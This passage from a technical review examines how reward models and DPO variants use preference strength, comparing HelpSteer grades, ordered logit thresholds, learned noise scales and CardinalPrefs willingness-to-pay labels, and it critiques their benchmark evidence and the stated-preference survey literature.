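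Chittepu and colleagues instead propose a new kind of judgment, in which a rater says which of two preferences is stronger. A rater would presumably call the medical preference stronger than the spelling one. Training then uses the spelling pair's current gap as the margin for the medical pair, so the medical gap has to grow beyond it. The margin is held fixed at each step, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by shrinking or reversing the spelling gap. Raters never have to give a number or interpret a word like "significantly", and they can compare preferences across prompts.

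In their main experiment, they derived these judgments from the UltraFeedback scores. An automatic judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of ordinary DPO on 62.4% of prompts, compared with 61.3% for margins taken directly from the scores and 54.9% for a fixed margin. With 5,000 comparisons and judgments from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the figures were 62.2%, 56.9% and 53.1%, in the same order. The judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour methods that fit that dataset closely. Neither experiment used human raters, so it remains unclear how reliably people can say which of two preferences is stronger.

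## HelpSteer: seven grades with boundaries learned from the data

Meta chose by hand how wide a gap to require for each grade. With enough graded comparisons, a developer can instead estimate from the labels where one grade ends and the next begins. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published two sets of human grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and researchers have used them to try both approaches.

### The raters and their scales

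For the earlier dataset, NVIDIA hired about 1,000 raters in the United States through Scale AI. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains that these raters read two outputs for each prompt and scored each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three raters scored each output, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

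To measure agreement, NVIDIA used a version of Cohen's κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size. For helpfulness, κ started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three most similar scores for each output. Dropping the outputs on which scores still differed by more than 2 points raised it to 0.791. By then, NVIDIA and Scale AI had thrown out about half of the annotations.

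The raters also compared the two outputs directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) lists six grades, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2") through −1 and +1 ("slightly better") to +3. Raters could reject both outputs as invalid but couldn't call a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences. For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three most similar labels, dropped the pair if they spanned more than 2 grades, and rounded the average to a whole number. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843, but much of that rise is automatic because the filter selects labels that are similar.

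The seventh grade, 0, comes only from this averaging. Given the filter, a pair gets a 0 only when the remaining raters all said "slightly better" but disagreed about which output was better. For example, labels of −1, −1 and +1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. About 22% of pairs have this grade, though none of their remaining raters said that the outputs were equal.

HelpSteer3 is more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, work experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in the 13 languages other than English.

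Raters from two companies used the same six grades differently. Scale AI's raters judged the general, science and code questions, and their labels were most often near −2 or +2. The multilingual raters, from Translated, gave labels that cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the outputs therefore closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, a "better" from Scale AI stands for a smaller difference than a "better" from Translated.

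### Ratings against comparisons

HelpSteer2 has two kinds of judgment on the same outputs from the same pool of raters, so NVIDIA could test which makes better training data. From the ratings it trained a regression model, which predicts an output's helpfulness score and minimises the squared error. From the comparisons it trained Bradley–Terry models with three losses: the plain one, Llama 2's margin loss with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and a new scaled loss,

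$$L = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is again 1, 2 or 3. A "much better" pair then counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs.

The scaled loss increases the penalty for misranking a strong preference, but it does less than the margin loss to widen the gap between scores once the winner is well ahead. When the winner of a "much better" pair is 1 point ahead, the two losses have similar gradients (0.81 for the scaled loss and 0.88 for the margin loss). At 4 points ahead, the gradient is 0.05 for the scaled loss and 0.27 for the margin loss.

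For the same reason, scaling records preference strength poorly. If everyone who judges a pair uses the same grade, the weight multiplies both sides of the vote and cancels out. The spelling slip and the dangerous medical advice, each with 99% of raters on one side, both still have a gap of 4.6. The gap changes only if the two sides use different grades. If the 99% call the safe medical answer much better and the 1% call the dangerous one slightly better, the best-fitting gap is log(99 × 3), or 5.7.

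NVIDIA trained all these models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse output. The score is the accuracy averaged over four categories. The regression model reached 93.0. The Bradley–Terry models did as follows:

| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
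| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons alone performed about equally well. Training on ratings and then on comparisons did slightly better than either, which suggests that each kind of judgment contains information the other lacks. Comparisons add detail, since raters consistently preferred one of two outputs in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Early in the project, NVIDIA tried to turn differences between ratings into comparison labels and got poor results.

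A score of 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, so a developer can use ratings to compare outputs across prompts, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow. This works only if raters apply the scale in the same way to a cooking question and a legal one. The scale also stops at 4, so the largest difference it can record is four times the smallest, no matter how dangerous an output's medical advice is.

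The scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the margin loss is uncertain because it was reported without error bars and the best loss varied by category. Among the models that started from Llama, the plain loss was best on reasoning, the margin loss on safety and ordinary chat, and the scaled loss on hard chat questions, so a different weighting of the categories could change the order. NVIDIA later stopped using RewardBench to compare strong reward models, partly because the best ones scored above 95% and partly because superficial cues, such as a box around the correct result of a math problem, revealed some answers.

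The differences between the three losses nearly vanished when NVIDIA used them in DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the resulting models scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled), with confidence intervals of almost 3 points either way. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 85.0, so the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than how NVIDIA used the grades.

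### Grades as probabilities

Another approach, which Apple's researchers used, converts each grade into a probability. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, present it, this soft-label loss is

$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where p might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades from strongest to weakest. The loss is smallest when the gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which gives gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. A single label therefore has a finite best-fitting gap, which it never has under the plain loss.

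Soft labels do separate the two examples. If raters split 99 to 1 as before, and everyone grades the spelling pair as "slightly better" (0.75) and the medical pair as "significantly better" (0.95), the best-fitting gaps are 1.1 and 2.8. But setting p to 0.75 means assuming that a quarter of raters would choose the misspelt version, when only 1% do. The developer has invented disagreement to encode a weak preference, and the size of the gap depends on how much they invent.

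### The ordered logit model

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin, scaled and soft-label losses all depend on hand-picked numbers, and that none comes from a model of how raters choose a grade. They propose instead the ordered logit model, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It extends the Rao–Kupper model of ties to more than three possible answers.

Positive HelpSteer labels favour the second output, so take Δ here as the second output's score minus the first's. The rater perceives Δ plus logistic noise. Six thresholds, written ζ, cut the line of possible perceptions into seven intervals:

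$$\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$$

The rater gives label 0 if the perceived difference lies between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁, label 1 if it lies between ζ₁ and ζ₂, label 2 if it lies between ζ₂ and ζ₃, and label 3 if it lies above ζ₃. The negative labels work the same way on the other side. The perceived difference falls below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − Δ), so the probability of an interval is the value at its upper end minus the value at its lower end. For label 2,

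$$P(2) = \sigma(\zeta_3-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta)$$

The loss is −log of the probability of the label that the raters gave. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model.

To take an example, put the thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and let the gap be 2. Then

$$P(2) = \sigma(1) - \sigma(-0.5) = 0.731 - 0.378 = 0.354$$

Of the other labels, label 3 has a probability of about 27%, label 1 about 20%, label 0 about 11%, and the three negative labels together about 8%. If the raters gave label 2, the loss is 1.04. Widening the gap to 5 would lower the probability of label 2 to 9% and raise the loss to 2.4, because a gap that wide makes "much better" the likely answer. The loss for label 2 is lowest at a gap of 2.25, halfway between its two thresholds, whereas a wider gap always lowers the margin loss.

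With these thresholds, the model clearly separates the spelling slip from the medical error. The best-fitting gap is about 1 if 99% of raters call the correct spelling slightly better, and about 7.6 if 99% call the safe medical answer much better. The margin loss also gave 7.6 for the medical pair, but only because Meta had set the margin to 3, whereas here the 3 is a threshold that training can estimate.

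However, the model fits the spelling pair poorly. At a gap of 1, it gives "slightly better" a probability of only 24%, although nearly everyone chose it. The noise has the same spread for every pair, which is too wide for a pair where all the raters see the same tiny difference.

### Symmetry and the need for a penalty

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if swapping the two outputs only flips the sign of the label, the thresholds must be symmetric, with ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ. The chance of a +3 at a gap of r is σ(r − ζ₃), and the chance of a −3 at a gap of −r is σ(r + ζ₋₃). These must be equal for every r, so ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃. The same reasoning then applies to the other thresholds, working inwards from the outermost grades. The symmetric model has three thresholds to learn instead of six.

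HelpSteer2 comes close to this symmetry but may not quite have it. Raters slightly preferred the second output in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. They may favour whatever they read last, which would break the condition. The difference could also arise without breaking it, if stronger language models wrote more of the second outputs.

Training also needs a penalty on large thresholds. In the example above, label 2 had a probability of 35%. Doubling the gap and all the thresholds raises it to 61%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%, because the noise becomes small compared with the intervals. If every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up the gaps and thresholds always lowers the total loss, so there is no finite best solution. Real labels are too noisy for a simple model to fit perfectly, but a large network can come close by memorising them. When Afsharrad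 and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 without a penalty, the thresholds and scores kept growing.

They therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This stops the growth, but it brings back a number chosen by hand. They searched over values of λ and chose different ones, between 0.1 and 5, for different models and datasets. The choice affects the overall scale of the scores, and because squaring penalises the outer thresholds most, it may also affect the spacing between grades. So a developer can't use the learned thresholds alone to determine how much stronger "much better" is than "better".

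### What learned thresholds gained

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which the worse output may differ by a single word. The table compares the symmetric ordered logit model with whichever of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses did best in each case:

| Dataset and model | RM-Bench, best of the three | RM-Bench, ordered logit | RewardBench, best of the three | RewardBench, ordered logit |
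|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 | 67.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

The ordered logit model beats the other three methods in 7 of the 12 averages. If all four were equally good, it would come first in about 3, so this is some evidence in its favour. But two of the seven wins are by 0.3 points or less, each setting has only one random seed, and the ordered logit model had an extra hyperparameter, λ, to tune.

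The variation between runs also seems large. The version with six free thresholds can represent everything that the symmetric version can, and has only three more parameters among billions, yet its averages are lower in 10 of the 12 cases, once by 7.9 points. Differences of two or three points between losses therefore probably mean little. The results also don't clearly support NVIDIA's preference for scaling over margins, since the scaled loss had a higher average than the margin loss in 7 of the 12 cases and a lower one in 5.

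More seriously, these benchmark results leave out a plain Bradley–Terry model. They only compare ways of using grades, so we can't tell from them whether using grades works better than ignoring them.

A second test measured how well the models predict the label itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric ordered logit model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For the other losses, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds after training, and the best of these models came within one grade 48.7% of the time. That comparison overstates the ordered logit model's advantage. About 22% of all HelpSteer2 labels are 0 and another 33% are −1 or +1, so if the test pairs have the same mix, always predicting 0 would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. The other models did worse than this constant guess.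 Their thresholds came from gaps on pairs they had already trained on, which may have been much wider than gaps on new pairs. The ordered logit model beats the constant guess by 8 points on exact labels and 17 points within one grade. It did better on HelpSteer3, which has a larger training set, with about 55% of labels exactly right and 85% within one grade.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested robustness by moving labels up or down one grade at random. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% even when they moved every label, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. They interpret this as robustness to raters who consistently judge too strongly or too weakly. But random moves in both directions largely average out over similar pairs, unlike a consistent bias, so the test doesn't show whether Scale AI's raters and Translated's can share one set of thresholds.

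### Are the errors really 87% smaller?

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, its error margin is the worse output's score minus the better one's. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors with a mean margin of 3.83. The symmetric ordered logit model made 282 errors with a mean margin of 0.50, which is 87% smaller. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model makes its mistakes with low confidence, on ambiguous pairs.

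The two models don't score on the same scale, though. Nothing in the plain loss limits the range of the scores, and one of NVIDIA's Bradley–Terry models gave RewardBench outputs scores from −33.5 to 2.7. The ordered logit model has a penalty that keeps its scores small. The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordered logit model, in both cases about five times the mean error. Dividing the plain model's scores by 7.6 would make its mean error 0.50 and its largest about 2.6, almost the same as the ordered logit model's, without changing any rankings. If the developer also divided β (the penalty for drifting from the starting model) by 7.6, the optimal solution for reinforcement learning would stay the same too.

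A proper comparison would divide each model's errors by the spread of its scores, but Afsharrad and colleagues don't report that spread. The two distributions could have different shapes despite their matching means and maxima, but most of the 87% probably comes from a change of unit. The fall from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on the unit. It is the study's only direct evidence that learning from grades works better than ignoring them, and it comes from a single pair of models.

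### A separate noise scale for each prompt

The poor fit to the spelling pair suggests letting the spread of the noise vary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, sets out an ordinal model with a spread q for each prompt, in which every distance from a threshold becomes (ζ − Δ)/q. With many raters per pair and known thresholds, the labels would then reveal both the gap and the spread. Let a be the log odds that a rater's perceived difference is above ζ₁, and b the log odds that it is above ζ₂. Then

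$$q = \frac{\zeta_2-\zeta_1}{a-b}$$

If 99% of raters are above a threshold of 0.5 and only 1% are above 1.5, q is 0.11 and the gap is 1. The model can now fit a tiny difference that everyone sees. But HelpSteer keeps only about three labels per pair, far too few to estimate these percentages.

The training method in the paper is therefore simpler. It adds a learned scale to DPO with margins, in one of two places:

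$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{q}\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{q}-m\right)$$

For a "much better" pair with a margin of 3 and a q of 2, the left-hand version still requires a gap of 3 but penalises a shortfall less heavily, while the right-hand version requires a gap of 6.

The paper proves that, even if (Δ − m)/q were known for every pair, the left-hand version could determine q only if the margins can't be written as differences between fixed values of the outputs. Suppose A beats B with a margin of 1, B beats C with a margin of 1, and A beats C with a margin of 2. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for the three outputs reproduce these margins, so a change in the rewards can offset any change in q. Grades that add up perfectly like this, as a good measure of value should, therefore contain no information about the noise. If A instead beats C with a margin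 of 3, no such values exist. Adding the known quantities for A–B and B–C and subtracting the one for A–C then cancels all the rewards and leaves 1/q.

Excluding records that compare an output with itself, no prompt in the HelpSteer2 training data meets the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 do. The method therefore estimates q indirectly. It trains five auxiliary language models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and uses each one to compute gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict q, kept between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. Prompts on which the auxiliary models fall short of the margin tend to get a larger q, whether because raters disagree, the question is hard or the auxiliary models are at fault.

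The strongest version also divides each output's log-probability ratio by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a reward model preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO on 68.0% of 400 prompts and on 65.3% of another 800. Results on the 800 prompts show which ingredients mattered:

| Method | Grades | Length adjustment | Learned scale | Win rate against DPO |
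|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with margins | Yes | No | No | 54.8% |
| Left-hand version | Yes | No | Yes | 55.8% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| Strongest version with q fixed at 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 56.6% |
| Strongest version | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% |

SimPO, an existing method that ignores the grades, did at least as well as any version except the strongest. The learned scale clearly helped when combined with the length adjustment. The strongest version, which used both, beat its fixed-scale counterpart 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.0). On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the strongest version had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 17.8% for the fixed scale and 16.4% for DPO. None of these controls removes only the grades, so we can't tell from them how much the grades contributed.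 All the models in the table come from a single training seed.

The gain also doesn't show that q measures noise in raters' judgments. An earlier variant trained the scale network to predict how much raters disagreed about each pair. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.015 with the actual disagreement, yet a small model trained with that scale still beat DPO on 56% of the 400 prompts. Because q depends only on the prompt, two pairs of answers to the same medical question share one value, even if one pair differs only in a misspelling and the other includes an answer that recommends a fatal dose.

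## CardinalPrefs: asking raters what an improvement is worth in money

The distance between grades such as "better" and "much better" isn't defined, so the developer has to choose it or estimate it from the labels. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters for an amount of money. A rater reads two outputs and states the most they would pay to get the better one, which is their willingness to pay. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, covers more than 25,000 pairs of outputs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's comparisons.

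### Why order alone can fail

CardinalPrefs starts its argument for collecting numbers by proving that no algorithm with only ordinal comparisons of outputs can always pick the model a person prefers. The proof needs only two prompts.

Suppose a developer can release model A or model B, which behave identically except on two prompts. On a medical question, A gives the right dose and B gives a dangerous one. On a request for a party invitation, A misspells a word and B spells everything correctly. Ana and Ben both prefer A's medical answer and B's invitation. But Ana cares more about the dose, so she prefers A overall, while Ben only writes invitations, so he prefers B.

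Ana and Ben give the same labels no matter how many comparisons of outputs the developer collects. An algorithm given only those labels must therefore choose the same model for both, which is wrong for Ben if it is A and wrong for Ana if it is B. Ana and Ben stand for two sets of preferences that one person might have. Whitfill and Slocum take that person to be the developer, so the theorem isn't about voting.

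The theorem shows that every ordinal method fails for some preferences, but not how often it fails for real ones. If A were better on both prompts, or if the developer had a third model that got both right, the labels would be enough. Over thousands of prompts, counting wins will usually favor the same model as weighting them by importance, unless one model's wins fall mostly on prompts that matter less. That could happen if training has mainly improved a model's style, but we would need data to know how common it is.

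The proof also doesn't show that raters have to supply numbers. The labels fail because each one concerns a single prompt. Asking Ana and Ben which of the two faults is worse would reveal how they differ without any numbers, and Chittepu and colleagues propose this kind of comparison between preferences. The theorem also assumes that labels are free of error, so it doesn't directly cover the Bradley–Terry model. The separate argument about spelling slips and medical errors is the one that applies to that model.

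### What the raters did

Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, at about $15 an hour. The raters put the better output on top and typed a number. The instructions defined this number as the most they would be happy to spend to get the better output rather than the worse one, though they never had to pay it. The raters reported that giving a number took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better output.

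The raters valued improvements in dollars for some pairs and relative to a reference improvement, which counted as 1, for others. The dataset combines both kinds of label to make it larger.

The paper is inconsistent about whether raters had a budget. A figure caption says the values come out of a fixed total budget across all prompts. But the instructions in the appendix don't mention a budget, and the conclusion lists willingness to pay with a fixed budget as future work. The raters therefore almost certainly had none. A budget would have forced trade-offs, as the fixed budgets of points in quadratic voting surveys do. Without one, a rater who judged 5,000 pairs at an average of $1 would have pledged $5,000, more than 330 hours' pay, and nothing in the task would have alerted them to the total.

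In one high-value pair from the dataset (6.34), the prompt asked for common data structures, and the rejected answer was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value pair (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the preferred one was more formal and informative. This ordering is reasonable, but telling a non-answer from a difference in tone is an easy test.

There is little evidence on how well the raters agree. Each pair in the training data has a value from only one rater. On a small separate set that several raters judged, their "congruence" was about 67%. If this is how often two raters picked the same winner, chance alone would give 50%, and the figure doesn't measure whether they named similar amounts. The raters also earned bonuses for congruence, which gave them a reason to answer as they expected others to.

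### From stated values to rewards

The training loss is the squared error

$$L = (\Delta - w)^2$$

where Δ is the preferred output's score minus the other's and w is the stated value. The loss is zero when the gap equals w, and it penalises a gap that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow. A single label therefore gives a finite best-fitting gap, with no margins or thresholds to set.

Suppose raters would pay 10 cents to fix the spelling slip and $10 to fix the dangerous dose. The best-fitting gaps are then 0.1 and 10, whereas Bradley–Terry gave 4.6 for both. The method also works better when many raters miss an error. If 60% of raters notice the wrong dose and the rest see no difference, fixing it is worth $6 on average, still 60 times as much as fixing the slip. Forced choices would instead give the wrong dose a smaller gap than the slip.

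Minimizing squared error fits the average answer, though, which a few careless answers can greatly distort. If one rater in a hundred typed $1,000 for the spelling slip, its average value would rise to $10.10, slightly above the value for the dose.

Treating these amounts as differences in value requires assuming that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have or have already spent. Fixing one dose is then worth as much as fixing 100 spelling slips. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, under this assumption, their method always picks the preferred model if it has values for every prompt and every pair of outputs. They also assume that a model's overall value is the sum of its outputs' values, weighted by their probabilities.

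Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation, because rescaling all of one person's values doesn't change that person's decisions. A rater who states $1, $2 and $9 then counts the same as one who states $10, $20 and $90. This also puts dollar amounts and values stated relative to a reference improvement on a similar scale. Dividing this way assumes that every rater's values should have the same spread, which is a normalisation choice that doesn't follow from the theorem.

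The experiments mostly use the same loss with DPO's rewards in place of a reward model's scores, a method called cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). Its learned gaps predicted stated values on held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO's. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only CDPO is trained to reduce this error. DPO's gaps could have a large error just because they are on the wrong scale. A fairer comparison would first multiply them by whatever constant fits best.

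### Do the values add up to the right model?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which raters could judge whole models, because the two models in each of its 401 cases differed on only three prompts. A rater compared the outputs on each prompt, stated a value for each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each used the prompt-level answers to choose a mixture of the two models. A mixture counted as correct if it gave more weight to a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other.

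CDPO was correct in 90.3% of cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the rater found CDPO's choice acceptable in 44 of these and DPO's in 16. Those figures add up to 60, which is 12 more than 48, so the rater must have been indifferent in 12 cases. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

If each model gives one fixed output per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins on more of the three prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total stated value. For a rater who would pay $5 for A's output on one prompt and $1 each for B's on the other two, DPO picks B and CDPO picks A. The experiment therefore tests whether raters choose between models by adding up their stated values, which they mostly do.

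This suggests the values are meaningful, since meaningless numbers wouldn't predict the choice better than a count of wins. But the same rater supplied both the values and the choice, and someone who has just typed 5, 1 and 1 may choose a model to match. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in pilots and expanded this one after it looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller. Weighing the wins changed the choice in 12% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how often the theorem's problem arises, at least with three prompts.

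### Training on simulated and real values

In the simulated run, a reward model replaced the human raters and scored pairs of outputs from UltraFeedback. CDPO used the difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which output scored higher. Each method trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the same reward model then scored the trained models' outputs on 1,000 new prompts. CDPO's gain in reward over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000.

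Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would perform better even with a tenth as much data. The step counts support that claim only for a seventh as much data, and only with perfect labels. The simulated values had no noise and came from the same model that did the grading, so the run shows how much accurate values could help but doesn't measure how much human raters' values do. The run also changed both the loss and the labels. A control that used squared error with the same target for every pair would have separated their effects.

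The last experiment repeated this training with the human values from CardinalPrefs:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the output the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

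Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rated each pair's importance and classified the difference between its outputs as substance or style. In line with the theory, CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but it gets more of the important pairs right in exchange for lower accuracy on style.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. Both methods are barely better than chance overall, and worse than chance on the measures of importance and substance. Weighting by stated value favours the method that trained on stated values. The style percentages match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so they may rest on a handful of pairs. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, CDPO won about ten more than DPO, or roughly one and a half standard errors. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

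The results also depend heavily on the drift penalty β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO's unweighted accuracy was 65.0%, against 50.0% for DPO. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, so they favoured the rejected output about two times in three. Changing this one setting moved CDPO's accuracy by 31 percentage points, far more than any gain in the table, and can push both methods well below chance, which makes the small differences between them hard to trust. Whitfill and Slocum call the result robust because CDPO was never behind DPO.

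### Do people pay what they say they would?

Economists have long used questions like these in contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as protecting a coastline from oil spills. The obvious worry is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay.

Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of hypothetical payments by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which combined 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, which supports the defence fairly well. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because a few studies had very large ratios.

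Later reviews found similar overstatement. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. Kanya et al. (2019) found a pooled ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.79, but individual ratios ran from 0.7 to 11.8. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, found an average overstatement of almost twofold across more than 130 studies.

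If raters overstate every value by the same factor, CardinalPrefs cancels the error when it divides by the standard deviation. But hypothetical bias seems to grow with the amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated $7.18 corresponds to a real payment of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 to $10.24. The larger stated value is 3.7 times the smaller, but the larger real payment is only 2.6 times the smaller, and dividing by a constant can't correct that difference. Some of this pattern may come from noise, since a survey with overstated values by chance will have both a high stated value and a high ratio of stated to real value.

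The bias also depends on the type of product. For direct questions, Schmidt and Bijmolt predict an overstatement of 9% for everyday goods and 28% for specialty goods, which buyers put more effort into finding. If the bias differed that much between two prompts, it would distort the ratio of their values by about 17%, much less than Bradley–Terry can. So hypothetical bias alone isn't a strong reason to prefer ordinal data, although all of these ratios compare different surveys and products rather than one rater's answers to different prompts.

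The reviews disagree about how to ask. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people to name a price, as CardinalPrefs did, was about 10 percentage points more accurate than inferring values from their choices between priced products. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options. Simple additions to a survey can also reduce the bias. According to Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, Penn and Hu found that asking people how certain they were cut the bias by 99%, stressing the importance of honest answers cut it by 95%, and warning them about the bias ("cheap talk") cut it by 41%.

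The evidence for cheap talk is weaker than that figure suggests. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies of it closely, and only three clearly found that it worked. As far as the appendix describes them, the CardinalPrefs instructions included none of these remedies.

### Does the amount grow with the stakes?

A more serious problem for measuring preference strength is insensitivity to scope, where people state much the same amount for a large benefit as for a small one. If a rater would pay $2 to correct a mild dosing error and $3 to correct a fatal one, the amounts look precise but reflect little of the difference the developer wanted to measure.

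The economist Jerry Hausman considers this the hardest problem to solve with such surveys. Hausman (2012) argues in *Contingent Valuation* that respondents often have no stable preferences to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". The OECD notes that he would rather have no number than one from contingent valuation.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as passing. A survey passes the standard test if people state a higher value for a larger benefit and the difference is statistically significant, so a large survey can pass with a tiny increase. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies in which one could judge whether the increase was big enough. They singled out a study by Chapman and colleagues, whose effect they considered significant but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues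 (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misread the study and that their criticism was invalid.

A lot of money has also been at stake in the argument. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* records that Hausman, Desvousges and others testified for oil and chemical companies before a US government panel on the method.

Defenders also point out that the alternatives are poor. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, presents surveys as a practical option when prices aren't available. For example, people may value a wilderness they will never visit, and their purchases generally won't reveal this. The same defence applies to chatbots, since no market prices one answer against another. But it only justifies asking raters, and doesn't show that their answers scale properly, which CardinalPrefs needs.

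Raters have an advantage over survey respondents because they see both outputs in full and value thousands of pairs, so they can compare each amount with their earlier ones. Their first few amounts may be arbitrary. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the first price people are shown influences their answers. If an arbitrary start scales all of a rater's later values by the same factor, dividing them by their standard deviation removes that factor.

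After normalisation, the values in CardinalPrefs have a single peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but that model assumes logistic noise around each pair's own gap, not a logistic spread of values across pairs. The thin tails do give some reason for concern about the data. If some errors are hundreds of times worse than others, a few values should be hundreds of times larger. Either the dataset contains few serious errors or raters compressed the differences.

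A scope test could distinguish these explanations. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes. A developer could similarly give raters versions of one medical answer with errors ranging from harmless to fatal, and check whether the stated values rise even roughly in proportion to the expected harm.

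### When a dollar doesn't have constant value

Even a perfectly honest rater can't pay more than they have. To see what this does to the values, suppose a rater has M dollars to spend and that their utility from money is its logarithm, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Paying w for an improvement of value v is worthwhile until

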